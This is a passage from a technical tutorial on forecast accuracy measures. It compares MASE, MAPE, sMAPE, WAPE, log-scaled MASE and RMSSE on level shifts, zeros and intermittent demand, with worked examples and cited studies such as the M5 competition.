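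### The naive forecast's own score as a diagnostic

When a method's MASE doubles from one year to the next, either the method has got worse or the series has become harder to forecast. The naive forecast can help distinguish these cases because it has no parameters that could be wrong. If its MASE on the holdout has also doubled, the series has changed. If its MASE has stayed near its usual value, it is more likely that the method has got worse.

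The next table gives the expected scores over a twelve-month holdout for the 120-month series. The last column is for a forecaster who knows the mean at the origin but nothing about later changes.

| Change | Naive, one step ahead, lag 1 | Seasonal naive, lag 12 | Mean at the origin, lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Jump of 10, five years before the origin | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
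| Jump of 10, just after the origin | 1.66 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Noise doubles after the origin | 1.96 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Noise halves after the origin | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Computing both naive forecasts helps to identify the kind of change. A level shift after the origin raises the seasonal naive forecast's score much more than the other's, while a change in volatility moves both scores in the same direction by similar amounts. An unusually low score can come from an old jump that inflated the scale. Two changes may also cancel out. If the series had an old jump and its noise then rose by 87%, the seasonal naive forecast would eventually score about 1 at lag 12, the same as if neither change had occurred.

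To use the diagnostic, the forecaster has to know what score to expect if the series' behaviour had not changed. The table uses a baseline of 1, but scores are normally higher for naive forecasts many steps ahead on a random walk and for exponential growth.

MASE also varies by chance. On the 120-month noise series, the seasonal naive forecast's score over a twelve-month holdout has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Scores between 0.5 and 1.5 are therefore unremarkable, and a twelve-month holdout is long enough to detect only a large change.

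When testers create the change themselves, they can measure a method's reaction directly. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, take real series and strengthen one feature, such as the trend or the variation in the seasonal pattern. They then compare the change in the forecast, $\Delta\hat{y}$, with the change in the actual values, $\Delta y$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum(\Delta\hat{y}-\Delta y)^2}{\sum(\Delta y)^2}}.$$

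The result is 0 if the forecast moves exactly as the series does and 1 if it doesn't react at all. Errors common to both forecasts cancel, so a series that was already hard to forecast doesn't count against the method. Ordinary data have no unaltered copy to compare with, so the naive forecast has to serve as the reference.

### Sorting series by the naive score

David, Bellot and Le Corff (2024), in *Variational quantization for state space models*, used the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast to select stationary and non-stationary series from a dataset of 10,000. The dataset, taken from the fashion-forecasting paper *HERMES* (2022), tracks the weekly visibility of particular garments on social media. The task was to forecast the fifth year from the first four, with a lag of 52 weeks in the MASE denominator. David and colleagues labelled the 1,000 series with the highest seasonal naive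 MASE as non-stationary and the 1,000 with the lowest as stationary, then reported each method's average MASE on both groups.

| Method | All 10,000 series | Labelled non-stationary | Labelled stationary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal naive | 0.881 | 1.455 | 0.536 |
| Theta | 0.844 | 1.314 | 0.615 |
| N-HiTS (a neural network) | 0.701 | 1.151 | 0.449 |
| David and colleagues' model | 0.692 | 1.116 | 0.440 |
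| The same model with data on influencers | 0.684 | 1.030 | 0.449 |

Data on what influencers wear should help most when a fashion suddenly takes off. Adding these data cut the model's MASE by 8% in the first group but raised it by 2% in the second.

Comparisons with the seasonal naive forecast are much less reliable, because David and colleagues chose the groups by its errors in the test year. Theta beats the seasonal naive forecast by 10% in the group where that forecast did badly and loses to it by 15% in the group where it did well. Some of that reversal would appear in any data sorted this way.

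The labels are doubtful because every dataset has a top tenth, whether or not any series has changed. If all 10,000 series were independent weekly noise around a fixed yearly pattern, the top tenth's average score would be about 22% above the overall average by chance alone. If all were random walks with steps of constant size, it would be roughly twice the overall average, because a year's errors share most of their steps. The actual figure was between these, at 65% above the overall average. Many series in the group may therefore wander a lot and be hard to forecast, but have behaved in the fifth year much as they always had. The histories were too short to test forecasts from several origins, so each label rests on a single year.

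The seasonal naive forecast should score about 1 on a series whose year-on-year changes stay the same size, but the "stationary" series averaged 0.536. Their year-on-year changes in the test year were only about half as large as in the past. Some had presumably become less volatile, and in others an old jump or a steep trend may have inflated the scale. A series that scores near 1 at several origins would be a better candidate for the "stationary" label.

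*HERMES* also classified the series by a more direct measure of change. In the test year, 3,087 series rose by more than 5% on average from the previous year, and 3,342 fell by more than 5%. By that definition, nearly two thirds of the series changed level, several times the number that David and colleagues labelled non-stationary.

A study of monthly data shows another difficulty with the naive score. In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) asked whether the training data can be used to tell in advance how forecastable a series is. He measured how much information a value gives about the value $h$ months later, then compared this dependence with forecast errors on 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition.

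The seasonal naive forecast had two roles in that study. Its training errors set the scale for every method, and its holdout errors were scored like those of any other method. Catt argues that this is not circular, because the two sets of errors come from different periods. The diagnostic relies on this score, which compares the forecast's holdout errors with the series' own historical error scale.

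The median MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, which served as both a test case and the scaling method, rose unexpectedly from 0.839 in the tenth of series with the weakest dependence to 1.235 in the tenth with the strongest. The median for exponential smoothing fell from 0.741 to 0.531. Catt attributes the rise to the denominator, because strongly seasonal series have small seasonal differences in the training data and dividing by a small scale inflates the score even when the errors are small. As a check, he tried the ordinary naive forecast, which does not supply the scale, and its scores improved with stronger dependence, as expected. He advises against using the scaling method as a test case in such studies.

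A small denominator can't be the whole explanation, though. If the holdout errors were as small as the training errors, the ratio would be the same however small both were. So on the series with strong dependence, the seasonal naive forecast must have made larger errors in the holdout than in the training data. Trends probably contributed, since Catt's measure also picks up trending series. On a steadily rising series with little noise, the seasonal naive forecast scores 1 for the first twelve months and 2 for months 13 to 18, when it has to reuse values that are two years old. Exponential growth would push the scores up further, again without any break in the behaviour of the series.

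The 0.839 at the other end is about what to expect from an unchanged series. Catt reports medians of single scaled errors, and the median absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.85 times its mean, so a median of 1 would already be high.

### Calculating the scale from other data

One remedy for an outdated scale is to calculate it from recent observations only. The table follows the 120-month series as data accumulate after a change, and shows the MASE of a forecaster who always knows the current mean. This MASE would be 0.71 throughout if nothing had changed.

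| Months since the change | Noise doubled, lag 1, all data | Noise doubled, lag 1, last 24 months | Jump of 10, lag 12, all data | Jump of 10, lag 12, last 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 120 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

After a change in volatility, the short window is clearly better. The scale from the full record still doesn't fully reflect the new volatility after ten years, while the 24-month scale does after two. After a level shift, the short window is much worse at first but better later. A year after the jump, all twelve seasonal differences in the window span it, and the score drops to 0.08. A year later, the score is back to normal.

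Short windows also make the scale noisier. On the noise series at lag 1, the scale has a coefficient of variation of 0.19 with 24 months of data and 0.08 with 120. Sprangers and colleagues required at least two full seasonal periods of history, which is 24 months for monthly data.

Another option is to recalculate the scale whenever the forecast origin moves. The scale then uses only data available at the time and gradually adapts, but scores are no longer comparable over time. After a jump, the seasonal MASE of equally accurate forecasts falls because the jump has entered the training data, so a chart of monthly scores would show an improvement that never happened. Recalculation can also reverse the ranking of two methods, as an earlier example showed. A scale fixed at the first origin avoids both problems but may become outdated.

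*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* raises a related objection. Models in that field are often trained on different periods of history, called calibration windows. If each model's MASE is scaled using its own window, the denominators differ and the scores are not comparable. For an average of several models with different windows, it isn't clear which training data to use. The review recommends relative MAE instead, which is discussed later. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) repeats the argument and also uses relative MAE.

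The objection is sound, but it applies only if the evaluator computes the scale from each model's own training window, which nothing requires. Suppose two models both miss by 3 on average, one trained on a calm year in which prices moved by 2 a day and the other on four years in which they moved by 4. The models score 1.5 and 0.75 with separate scales, but any common scale gives them equal scores. The review itself states that MASE ranks models in the same order as MAE, which is true only if the models share a denominator.

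The best window for the scale may also differ from the best one for the model. Hewamalage and colleagues note that dropping the oldest observations has little effect on exponential smoothing, which gives them little weight anyway. But the scale weights every difference equally, so two analysts could produce almost identical forecasts from 5 and 20 years of data and report very different MASE values.

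A third remedy is to exclude outliers from the calculation. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest this for measures that divide by the average level of a series, and the same idea works for MASE. Ignoring a single faulty reading brings the scale back to 1.13 and keeps the rest of the history in use. But the result then depends on the rule for identifying outliers, which other researchers need to know to reproduce the score.

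Removing spikes that will recur is also a mistake. Suppose six of the 120 months have isolated spikes of 10, and spikes are equally common in the holdout. Forecasting the usual level gives an MAE of 1.26. With the spikes included, the scale is 2.02 and the MASE is 0.62. Without them, the scale is 1.13 and the MASE is 1.12. The one-step naive forecast would have a MASE of 1.79 on the cleaned scale, which would wrongly suggest that the series had changed.

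Outlier filters that look at one value at a time will usually miss a level shift, because all the later values are normal for the new level. A forecaster who knows the date of the shift can instead drop the differences that span it, which leaves 118 of 119 at lag 1 and 96 of 108 at lag 12, and restores the scale to 1.13. This keeps most of the history and avoids the swings in scale that a short window produces. It works only if the shift was a one-off. Large steps are normal in a random walk, so treating the largest ones as breaks would make the scale too small and every later score too high.

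## MAPE and other errors scaled by the level of the series

An old level shift or an unusually calm training period can leave MASE with a scale that no longer fits the series. Percentage errors avoid this problem because they divide each error by the actual value being forecast. Related measures divide by another estimate of the level, and their behaviour on a changing series depends on which estimate they use.

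### Four measures

The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value for the same period. The *symmetric* version (sMAPE) divides it by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|Y_{T+h}-\hat{Y}_{T+h}|}{|Y_{T+h}|},\qquad \text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{2\,|Y_{T+h}-\hat{Y}_{T+h}|}{|Y_{T+h}|+|\hat{Y}_{T+h}|}.$$

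The *weighted absolute percentage error* (WAPE) adds up the absolute errors and divides the sum by the total of the actual values in the holdout. The *MAD/mean ratio* divides the MAE by the mean of the training data. (MAD, for mean absolute deviation, is another name for MAE.)

For the shop's naive forecasts, which predicted 59 when sales turned out to be 62, 61 and 65, the four measures nearly agree:

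| Measure | Divides by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPE | Each actual value | 5.8% |
| sMAPE | The average of each actual value and its forecast | 6.0% |
| WAPE | The holdout total, 188 | 5.9% |
| MAD/mean ratio | The training mean, 55.1 | 6.7% |

They differ much more when values are close to zero or the level of the series moves.

### Zeros and units

Eight of the twelve holdout months in the lubricant series had no sales, so MAPE is infinite for the historical mean forecast of 1.33 and undefined (zero divided by zero) for the naive forecast of 0. Hewamalage and colleagues note that some software skips months without sales. MAPE is then 39% for the mean and 100% for the naive forecast. This reverses their ranking by MAE because the forecasts for the eight skipped months no longer count. WAPE is defined as long as at least one holdout month has sales. Here it is 222% for the mean and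 100% for the naive forecast. On a single holdout, WAPE always ranks methods in the same order as MAE.

Values slightly above zero also cause problems for MAPE. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 6,882 monthly demand forecasts for 412 household and personal care products. Even with months of demand below 10 units excluded, many errors were larger than the demand itself, giving percentage errors above 100%. A percentage error that high may only mean that demand was low that month.

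Percentage errors also require a scale with a meaningful zero. If the temperature is 20 °C and the forecast was 22 °C, the error is 10%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is off by 3.6 °F out of 68 °F, or 5.3%, whereas MASE is the same in both units.

### The reward for low forecasts

On a positive series, a forecast of zero is never off by more than 100%, while a forecast that is too high can be off by any percentage. A forecaster who wants a low MAPE should therefore aim low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example by Kolassa and Schütz in which all values between 10 and 50 are equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 30, but 22 has a lower MAPE. For a forecast $f$ in that range, the expected MAPE is

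$$\frac{100}{40}\left[\int_{10}^{f}\frac{f-y}{y}\,dy+\int_{f}^{50}\frac{y-f}{y}\,dy\right]=2.5\left[60-2f+f\ln\frac{f^2}{500}\right].$$

The MAPE is 44.1% for a forecast of 30 and 38.2% for a forecast of 22, which is close to the forecast that minimizes it, $\sqrt{500}=22.4$. Lowering the forecast from 30 to 22 reduces the MAPE by 13% but raises the MAE by 16%, from 10 to 11.6.

MAPE weights each absolute error by $1/y$, so an error of a given size counts more when the outcome $y$ is low. The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to $p(y)/y$, where $p$ is the density of the outcome. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) calls this the (−1)-median and notes that it never exceeds the ordinary median and is sometimes far below it.

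When a series wanders, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE falls further below the median as the horizon grows. Suppose the logarithm of a series is a random walk whose steps are normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The median outcome at every horizon $h$ is the last value, $Y_T$, but the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is $Y_T e^{-h\sigma^2}$. If monthly steps are around 10% ($\sigma=0.1$), this forecast is 1% below the last value at one month ahead, 11% below at one year and 30% below at three years.

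The bias arises because the forecaster doesn't know the denominator in advance. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that dividing by the value observed later can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. MASE and the MAD/mean ratio avoid this bias because they divide by past observations. WAPE is identical to MAPE when the holdout has a single value, so it has the same bias there. In a long holdout, no one value affects the total much, so the bias mostly disappears unless the whole holdout could turn out high or low, as on a random walk.

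*N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) proposes correcting models trained to minimise MAPE by penalising errors above and below the actual value differently, with the penalties tuned on validation data. This helps with training, but evaluation with MAPE still favours low forecasts.

Davydenko and Fildes mainly studied whether managers improve statistical forecasts by adjusting them, and the choice of error measure affected the answer. The managers changed 4,779 of the forecasts, 71% of them upwards.

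| Adjustments | MAPE before | MAPE after | MASE before | MASE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward | 38.9% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Downward | 70.5% | 45.1% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| All | 47.9% | 56.9% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The managers' adjustments made the forecasts 19% worse by MAPE but 6% better by MASE. Upward adjustments tend to do the most harm in months when demand turns out to be low, and MAPE magnifies that harm by dividing by the low demand. A few extreme percentage errors account for much of the rest of the increase in MAPE. When Davydenko and Fildes trimmed 2% of the percentage errors, MAPE rose only from 34.5% before adjustment to 37.2% after. The adjustments lowered the median percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0%.

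### The asymmetry of sMAPE

If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 33%, but it is 50% if the two values are swapped. sMAPE is symmetric in the sense that it is 40% in both cases.

sMAPE is not symmetric around a given actual value, because it is higher for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a percentage error of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 10.5% and 9.5%. For forecasts of 50 and 150, the sMAPEs are 67% and 40%.

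In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman describes how often experts have been confused about percentage errors. He and Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry wrong in their 2006 paper. Early definitions of sMAPE left the absolute values out of the denominator, so the measure could be negative. Hyndman also could not reproduce the M3 competition's published sMAPE figures with any of the definitions. He prefers to use MAPE where it makes sense and MASE elsewhere.

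The M4 competition nevertheless combined sMAPE with MASE, and forecasters still disagree about sMAPE. In a 2025 special feature on the measure in *Foresight*, Slawek Smyl proposed a variant for series with many zeros. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes that nobody should use sMAPE. He objects that it takes its maximum value whenever the actual value is zero, whatever the forecast. In a month without lubricant sales, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 would both score 200%.

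### Proportional and additive change

Percentage errors work well on series that grow exponentially. For the series that grows by 5% a period, the naive forecast for the next period misses by $0.05/1.05=4.8\%$ of the actual value regardless of how much training data there is, while its MASE rises as the training data gets longer. The last column of the table previews a remedy discussed below.

| Periods of growth in the training data | MAPE | MASE | MAD/mean ratio | MASE on logarithms |
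| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.30 | 6.3% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 2.74 | 13.2% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 10.00 | 47.9% | 1.00 |

Now suppose a series falls by 1 a month, from 190 to 100 in the training data and then from 100 to 10 in the holdout, and every forecast misses by 5. The scale at lag 1 is 1, so every scaled error is 5. The percentage error rises from 5% to 50%, although the error in units stays the same. MAPE over the holdout is 13%, and the last 21 of the 91 months contribute about half of it.

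MAPE therefore suits series whose typical changes are a steady percentage of their level, as those of the S&P 500 were between 1950 and 2009. MASE suits series whose typical changes are the same size at any level, such as a random walk with steps of constant size. If the steps average 1 in absolute size, the one-step naive forecast has a percentage error of about 1% when the walk is near 100 and 5% when it is near 20, but its expected MASE is about 1 in both places. A forecaster can check which kind a series is by plotting its absolute changes against its level to see whether the changes grow with the level.

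A level shift changes MAPE even after the forecasts have adjusted. If sales jump from about 50 to about 80 and the average error stays at 4, MAPE falls from about 8% to 5%. Jumps of equal size also produce different percentage errors depending on their direction. Forecasts of the old level miss by 37.5% after a rise from 50 to 80 and by 60% after a fall from 80 to 50, while the scaled errors used in MASE are the same in both cases if the scales are equal. A change in volatility affects MAPE and MASE in much the same way. If the noise around a steady mean doubles, the best possible score on either measure roughly doubles.

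Seasonal series have high and low values every year, so MAPE weights their errors unevenly within a single holdout. Missing a peak of 200 by 40 counts the same as missing a trough of 20 by 4. Hewamalage and colleagues point out this drawback in electricity forecasting, where the peaks may matter most. WAPE gives the first error ten times the weight of the second.

Even on a series that suits it, MAPE does not measure how hard the series was to forecast. The stock-price model mentioned earlier had an error of only 1.3% but did worse than a forecast of no change. Chen and colleagues found a similar case with an error measured in index points. Another model had an error of 84 points, while the index moved by 83 on average. Dividing by the price level makes almost any short-term forecast look accurate, because prices are large compared with their daily changes.

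### When the mean moves

The MAD/mean ratio avoids most problems with zeros, since a training mean is rarely close to zero if the data are non-negative. It expresses the error as a percentage of the series' past average level. In the growth table it rises from 6.3% to 47.9% for the same forecast, because most of a long record comes from when the series was much smaller. On the falling series, the training mean is 145, so an error of 5 counts as 3.4% even when the actual value is 10.

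Level shifts have a slower effect. Suppose sales average 50 for five years and then 80, with an average forecast error of 4 throughout.

| Years since the shift | Training mean | MAD/mean ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 55 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 65 | 6.2% |
| 20 | 74 | 5.4% |

A manager who tracked this ratio would see it improve for two decades even though the forecasts had not. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* makes the same point about series with trends, where new data can change the ratio greatly, and describes MASE as steadier.

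WAPE divides by the mean of the holdout instead, so it isn't tied to old data, but a shift within the holdout distorts it. Suppose two series both start a twelve-month holdout at 100, and the forecaster misses the first month by 10 in each. That error adds 0.83 percentage points to WAPE if the series stays at 100, but 1.39 points if it drops to 20 after six months.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest basing the level on a moving window. The simplest version divides each error by the last value before the forecast origin. On the growing series, the one-step naive forecast then scores 5.0% for any length of history. The forecaster also has no incentive to aim low, because the denominator is fixed beforehand. If the last value is an outlier, it can distort the result, so an average of several recent values is safer.

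### Taking logarithms first

Another remedy for exponential growth is to take logarithms of the data and forecasts before computing MASE. A constant growth rate then becomes a constant difference. With 5% growth, consecutive logarithms always differ by $\ln 1.05=0.0488$, so the naive forecast of the next value has a MASE of 1 for any length of history. A forecast within 1% of the next value scores about 0.2 at most, whereas on the original scale it could score more than 1 after 100 periods.

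The numerator nearly equals a percentage error when the forecast is close, because $|\ln(\hat{Y}/Y)|\approx|\hat{Y}-Y|/Y$. Bosse and colleagues show that the numerator also measures the error in the predicted growth rate. Suppose an epidemic has 100 cases a week and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 223 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumed 0.1 would predict 149, and one who assumed 0.3 would predict 332. Their absolute errors are 73 and 109, but their errors on the logarithmic scale are both 0.4, because each missed the growth rate by 0.1 a week over four weeks.

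Bosse and colleagues scored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations on both the original and logarithmic scales. They used a generalisation of the absolute error that scores whole probability distributions. On the original scale, the worst scores came from predicting further increases after a peak. On the logarithmic scale, missing the start of a new wave was penalised more heavily. The models' rankings on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their average scores relative to one another changed considerably because large outbreaks no longer dominated the averages.

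The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the usual fix is to add a constant $a$ to every value and forecast, but the constant then affects the scores. Forecasting 1 case when there are none gives an error of $\ln 2=0.69$ with $a=1$ and $\ln 1001=6.9$ with $a=0.001$. In the COVID-19 data, $a=0.001$ gave the smallest locations the largest weight. The scores also depend on the units. With $a=1$, a forecast of 2,000 when the actual value is 1,000 has an error of 0.41 if the data are recorded in thousands and 0.69 if they are recorded in single units. Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size.

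Hewamalage and colleagues warn that taking logarithms also greatly reduces the impact of errors on series with exponential trends. This is the aim if proportional errors matter, but a company that pays for each unsold unit needs to know about errors in units. The best point forecast under absolute error is still the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome is in the middle, so MAPE's bias towards low forecasts disappears. With squared errors it becomes the geometric mean, as Tofallis proves for regression models in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean on a skewed series.

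On a series with additive changes, logarithms create the problem they are meant to solve. The series that fell from 190 to 100 in the training data has an average logarithmic change of $\ln(1.9)/90=0.0071$. When it later falls from 11 to 10, the naive forecast's logarithmic error is 0.095, which gives a MASE of 13.4, compared with 1 without logarithms.

### The case for percentage errors in business

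MAPE remains popular despite decades of criticism. According to Tofallis, surveys show that it is the most widely used accuracy measure in businesses and organisations, and *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* describes it as the most common one in its field. It is popular mainly because people understand it. For example, a sales manager knows what a 6% error means. But *Are you sure you're precise?* argues that a MASE of 1.3 doesn't really mean anything to practitioners, even though its denominator has an exact definition.

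Sometimes percentages are also the right unit. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives the examples of finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and pricing, where customers may respond more to relative than to absolute differences. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) recommends MAPE for values that are always positive and far from zero, such as the prices of expensive goods.

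MAPE's faults may matter little on such data. Armstrong and Collopy, in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, ranked up to 13 forecasting methods on 191 annual and quarterly series by six measures, then compared each ranking with the consensus of all six. MAPE's rankings agreed best with the consensus, with an average correlation of 0.90, though only slightly better than those of three other measures. The study predates MASE, and agreement with other measures doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

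Armstrong and Collopy still doubted that percentages help with decisions. The cost of a bad inventory forecast depends on the money tied up in stock or lost in sales, and a 50% error on a product that sells ten units may cost less than a 2% error on one that sells 10,000. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) illustrates the conflict with three hypothetical sets of population estimates. Their MAPEs were 2.5, 2 and 1.97, but a loss function that gave more weight to errors in large areas ranked them in the opposite order, with values of 2.9, 11.08 and 18.19. The paper acknowledges that, unlike percentages, its losses have no intuitive interpretation.

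A business that wants to keep MAPE can add the benchmark it lacks by also reporting the naive forecast's MAPE. The shop's forecasts that extended the average monthly rise had a MAPE of 2.5%, compared with 5.8% for forecasting no change. Both figures are easy to explain, and they are reliable because sales are far enough from zero.

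## RMSSE and the forecasts that each metric rewards

MAPE is not the only measure that can favour low forecasts. On a series with many zeros, MASE can too, because it averages absolute errors. Its counterpart built on squared errors is the *root mean squared scaled error* (RMSSE). Write $e_1,\dots,e_H$ for the forecast errors in the holdout, and $d_t$ for the difference between training observation $t$ and the one $m$ steps before it. Then

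$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{(e_1^2+\dots+e_H^2)/H}{(d_{m+1}^2+\dots+d_T^2)/(T-m)}}.$$

MASE averages the absolute values of the same errors and differences, and takes no square root.

The shop's naive forecasts missed by 3, 2 and 6, so their mean squared error is $49/3=16.33$. The squared monthly changes in the training data average $67/8=8.375$, and the RMSSE is $\sqrt{16.33/8.375}=1.40$, which happens to equal the MASE. If the errors had been 1, 1 and 9, the MASE would still be 1.40, but the RMSSE would be 1.82, because squaring gives the largest error most of the weight.

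### The median and the mean

Suppose a product sells nothing on 70% of days and 5 units on the other 30%, independently from day to day. Its median daily sales are 0 and its mean is 1.5. For a constant forecast $f$ between 0 and 5, the expected absolute error is

$$0.7f+0.3(5-f)=1.5+0.4f,$$

which is lowest at $f=0$. Raising the forecast slightly adds to the error on the 70% of days without sales and reduces it on only 30%. For any distribution, the expected absolute error stops falling when half the outcomes lie on each side of the forecast, which is at the median.

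The expected squared error is the variance of sales plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean:

$$5.25+(f-1.5)^2.$$

Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, and expected squared error is lowest at the mean. Dividing by a fixed scale changes neither result. Suppose each day's sales independently take one of two values 5 units apart, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Two days' sales then differ with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$, so the MASE scale is $0.42\times5=2.1$ and the RMSSE scale is $\sqrt{0.42\times25}=3.24$.

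| Forecast | MAE | MASE | Root mean squared error | RMSSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 every day | 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.74 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 every day | 2.1 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 0.71 |

A shop that ordered according to the forecast with the lower MASE would never stock the product.

RMSSE favours the mean only when the holdout is reasonably long. With a single holdout day, the square root cancels the squaring, so RMSSE is a scaled absolute error and the zero forecast again scores best. Over 28 days, the constant forecast with the lowest expected RMSSE is about 1.46, which is close to the mean.

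Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulation included a similar process, in which sales occurred in 30% of periods and averaged 5 units. TimesFM-3 predicts nine *deciles*, the values that divide the distribution of possible outcomes into tenths, and uses the middle one, the median, as its point forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tried using the average of the nine instead. The ranges below cover the four training lengths.

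| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| Historical mean | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |

TimesFM-3's median forecast had a lower MASE than six methods designed for *intermittent demand* (sales with many zeros), but a forecast of zero had an even lower MASE. Replacing the median with the average of the deciles from the same predicted distribution raised the model's MASE by about a third and lowered its RMSSE. It also removed nearly all of the model's tendency to forecast too little.

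Bai and Chu's *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), a study of more than 19,000 sparse series, likewise warns that absolute-error measures can reward an all-zero forecast. The problem arises even if nobody fits a model by minimising absolute errors. Modern Forecasting points out that choosing among finished forecasts by MAE also selects those closest to the median. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which researchers train their own model on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors, then compare them all by MAE. This gives the new model an unfair advantage, because it is the only one trained to predict the median.

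### The M5 competition

RMSSE became well known through M5, a 2020 competition in which 5,507 teams forecast daily unit sales at Walmart 28 days ahead. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that many series contained a lot of zeros, so absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero, whereas the organisers wanted forecasts of average sales. RMSSE could also be computed for every series, unlike percentage errors or errors relative to a benchmark.

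The organisers used lag 1. They calculated each product's scale from its first sale onward because many products went on sale after the records began. Suppose the product in the example above had been on sale for only the last 200 days of a 1,913-day record. Including the earlier zeros would lower its scale from 3.24 to 1.05 and roughly triple its RMSSE. The rule removes only leading zeros, so a long stock-out later in the record still lowers the scale.

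The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, or 30,490 series. The organisers also scored totals by product, department, category, store and state, which made 42,840 series at twelve levels of aggregation. Their measure, the *weighted RMSSE* (WRMSSE), weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data and gave all twelve levels equal weight. The single series for Walmart's total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The three most detailed levels contained 99.6% of the series but had a quarter of the weight.

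The teams submitted forecasts for the product-store series only, and the organisers added them up to get the totals, which is another reason to forecast the mean. If 1,000 products sell independently like the one in the example, their total averages 1,500 units a day with a standard deviation of 72, but their medians add up to zero. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) argues that only squared errors suit forecasts that have to add up, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Medians and the forecasts that minimise MAPE generally lack this property.

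The weights had a large effect on the results. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, reports that the second-place team beat a simple exponential smoothing benchmark overall but on only 6.7% of series. Kolassa attributes the low share to the team's use of whole numbers.

### What retail studies use now

Researchers still use RMSSE widely for retail and intermittent demand, but many adapt the M5 version. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) and *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) both use it, arguing that absolute and percentage errors are poorly suited to intermittent data. For daily sales, *The cost of ensembling* replaces lag 1 with lag 7, since sales usually follow a weekly pattern. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) keeps lag 1 but drops the revenue weights, because a manufacturer planning production needs to know how many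 cars it will sell. It also reports bias separately.

*Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) still uses WRMSSE as its main measure on the M5 data. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which describes a family of forecasting libraries, reports WRMSSE for only one of three forecast origins, because the M5 organisers defined the weights for one period. It reports MASE and the unscaled root mean squared error for all three. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) dropped MAPE on M5 because of the zeros in the data and switched to WAPE, which uses absolute errors and so still favours the median.

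*Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) reports RMSSE and MAE with and without rounding the forecasts, since shops can't sell fractions of a product. Rounding can undo the benefit of RMSSE. If a product sells one unit on 30% of days, the mean forecast of 0.3 rounds to zero, and its RMSSE rises from 0.71 to 0.85.

A planner deciding how much stock to hold may need a high quantile of demand rather than the median or mean. The shop in the example needs 5 units to cover demand on at least 90% of days. A *quantile loss* rewards a forecast of 5 by penalising each unit of under-forecasting nine times as much as each unit of over-forecasting. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a comparison of methods that forecast whole distributions, reports scaled quantile losses along with RMSSE.

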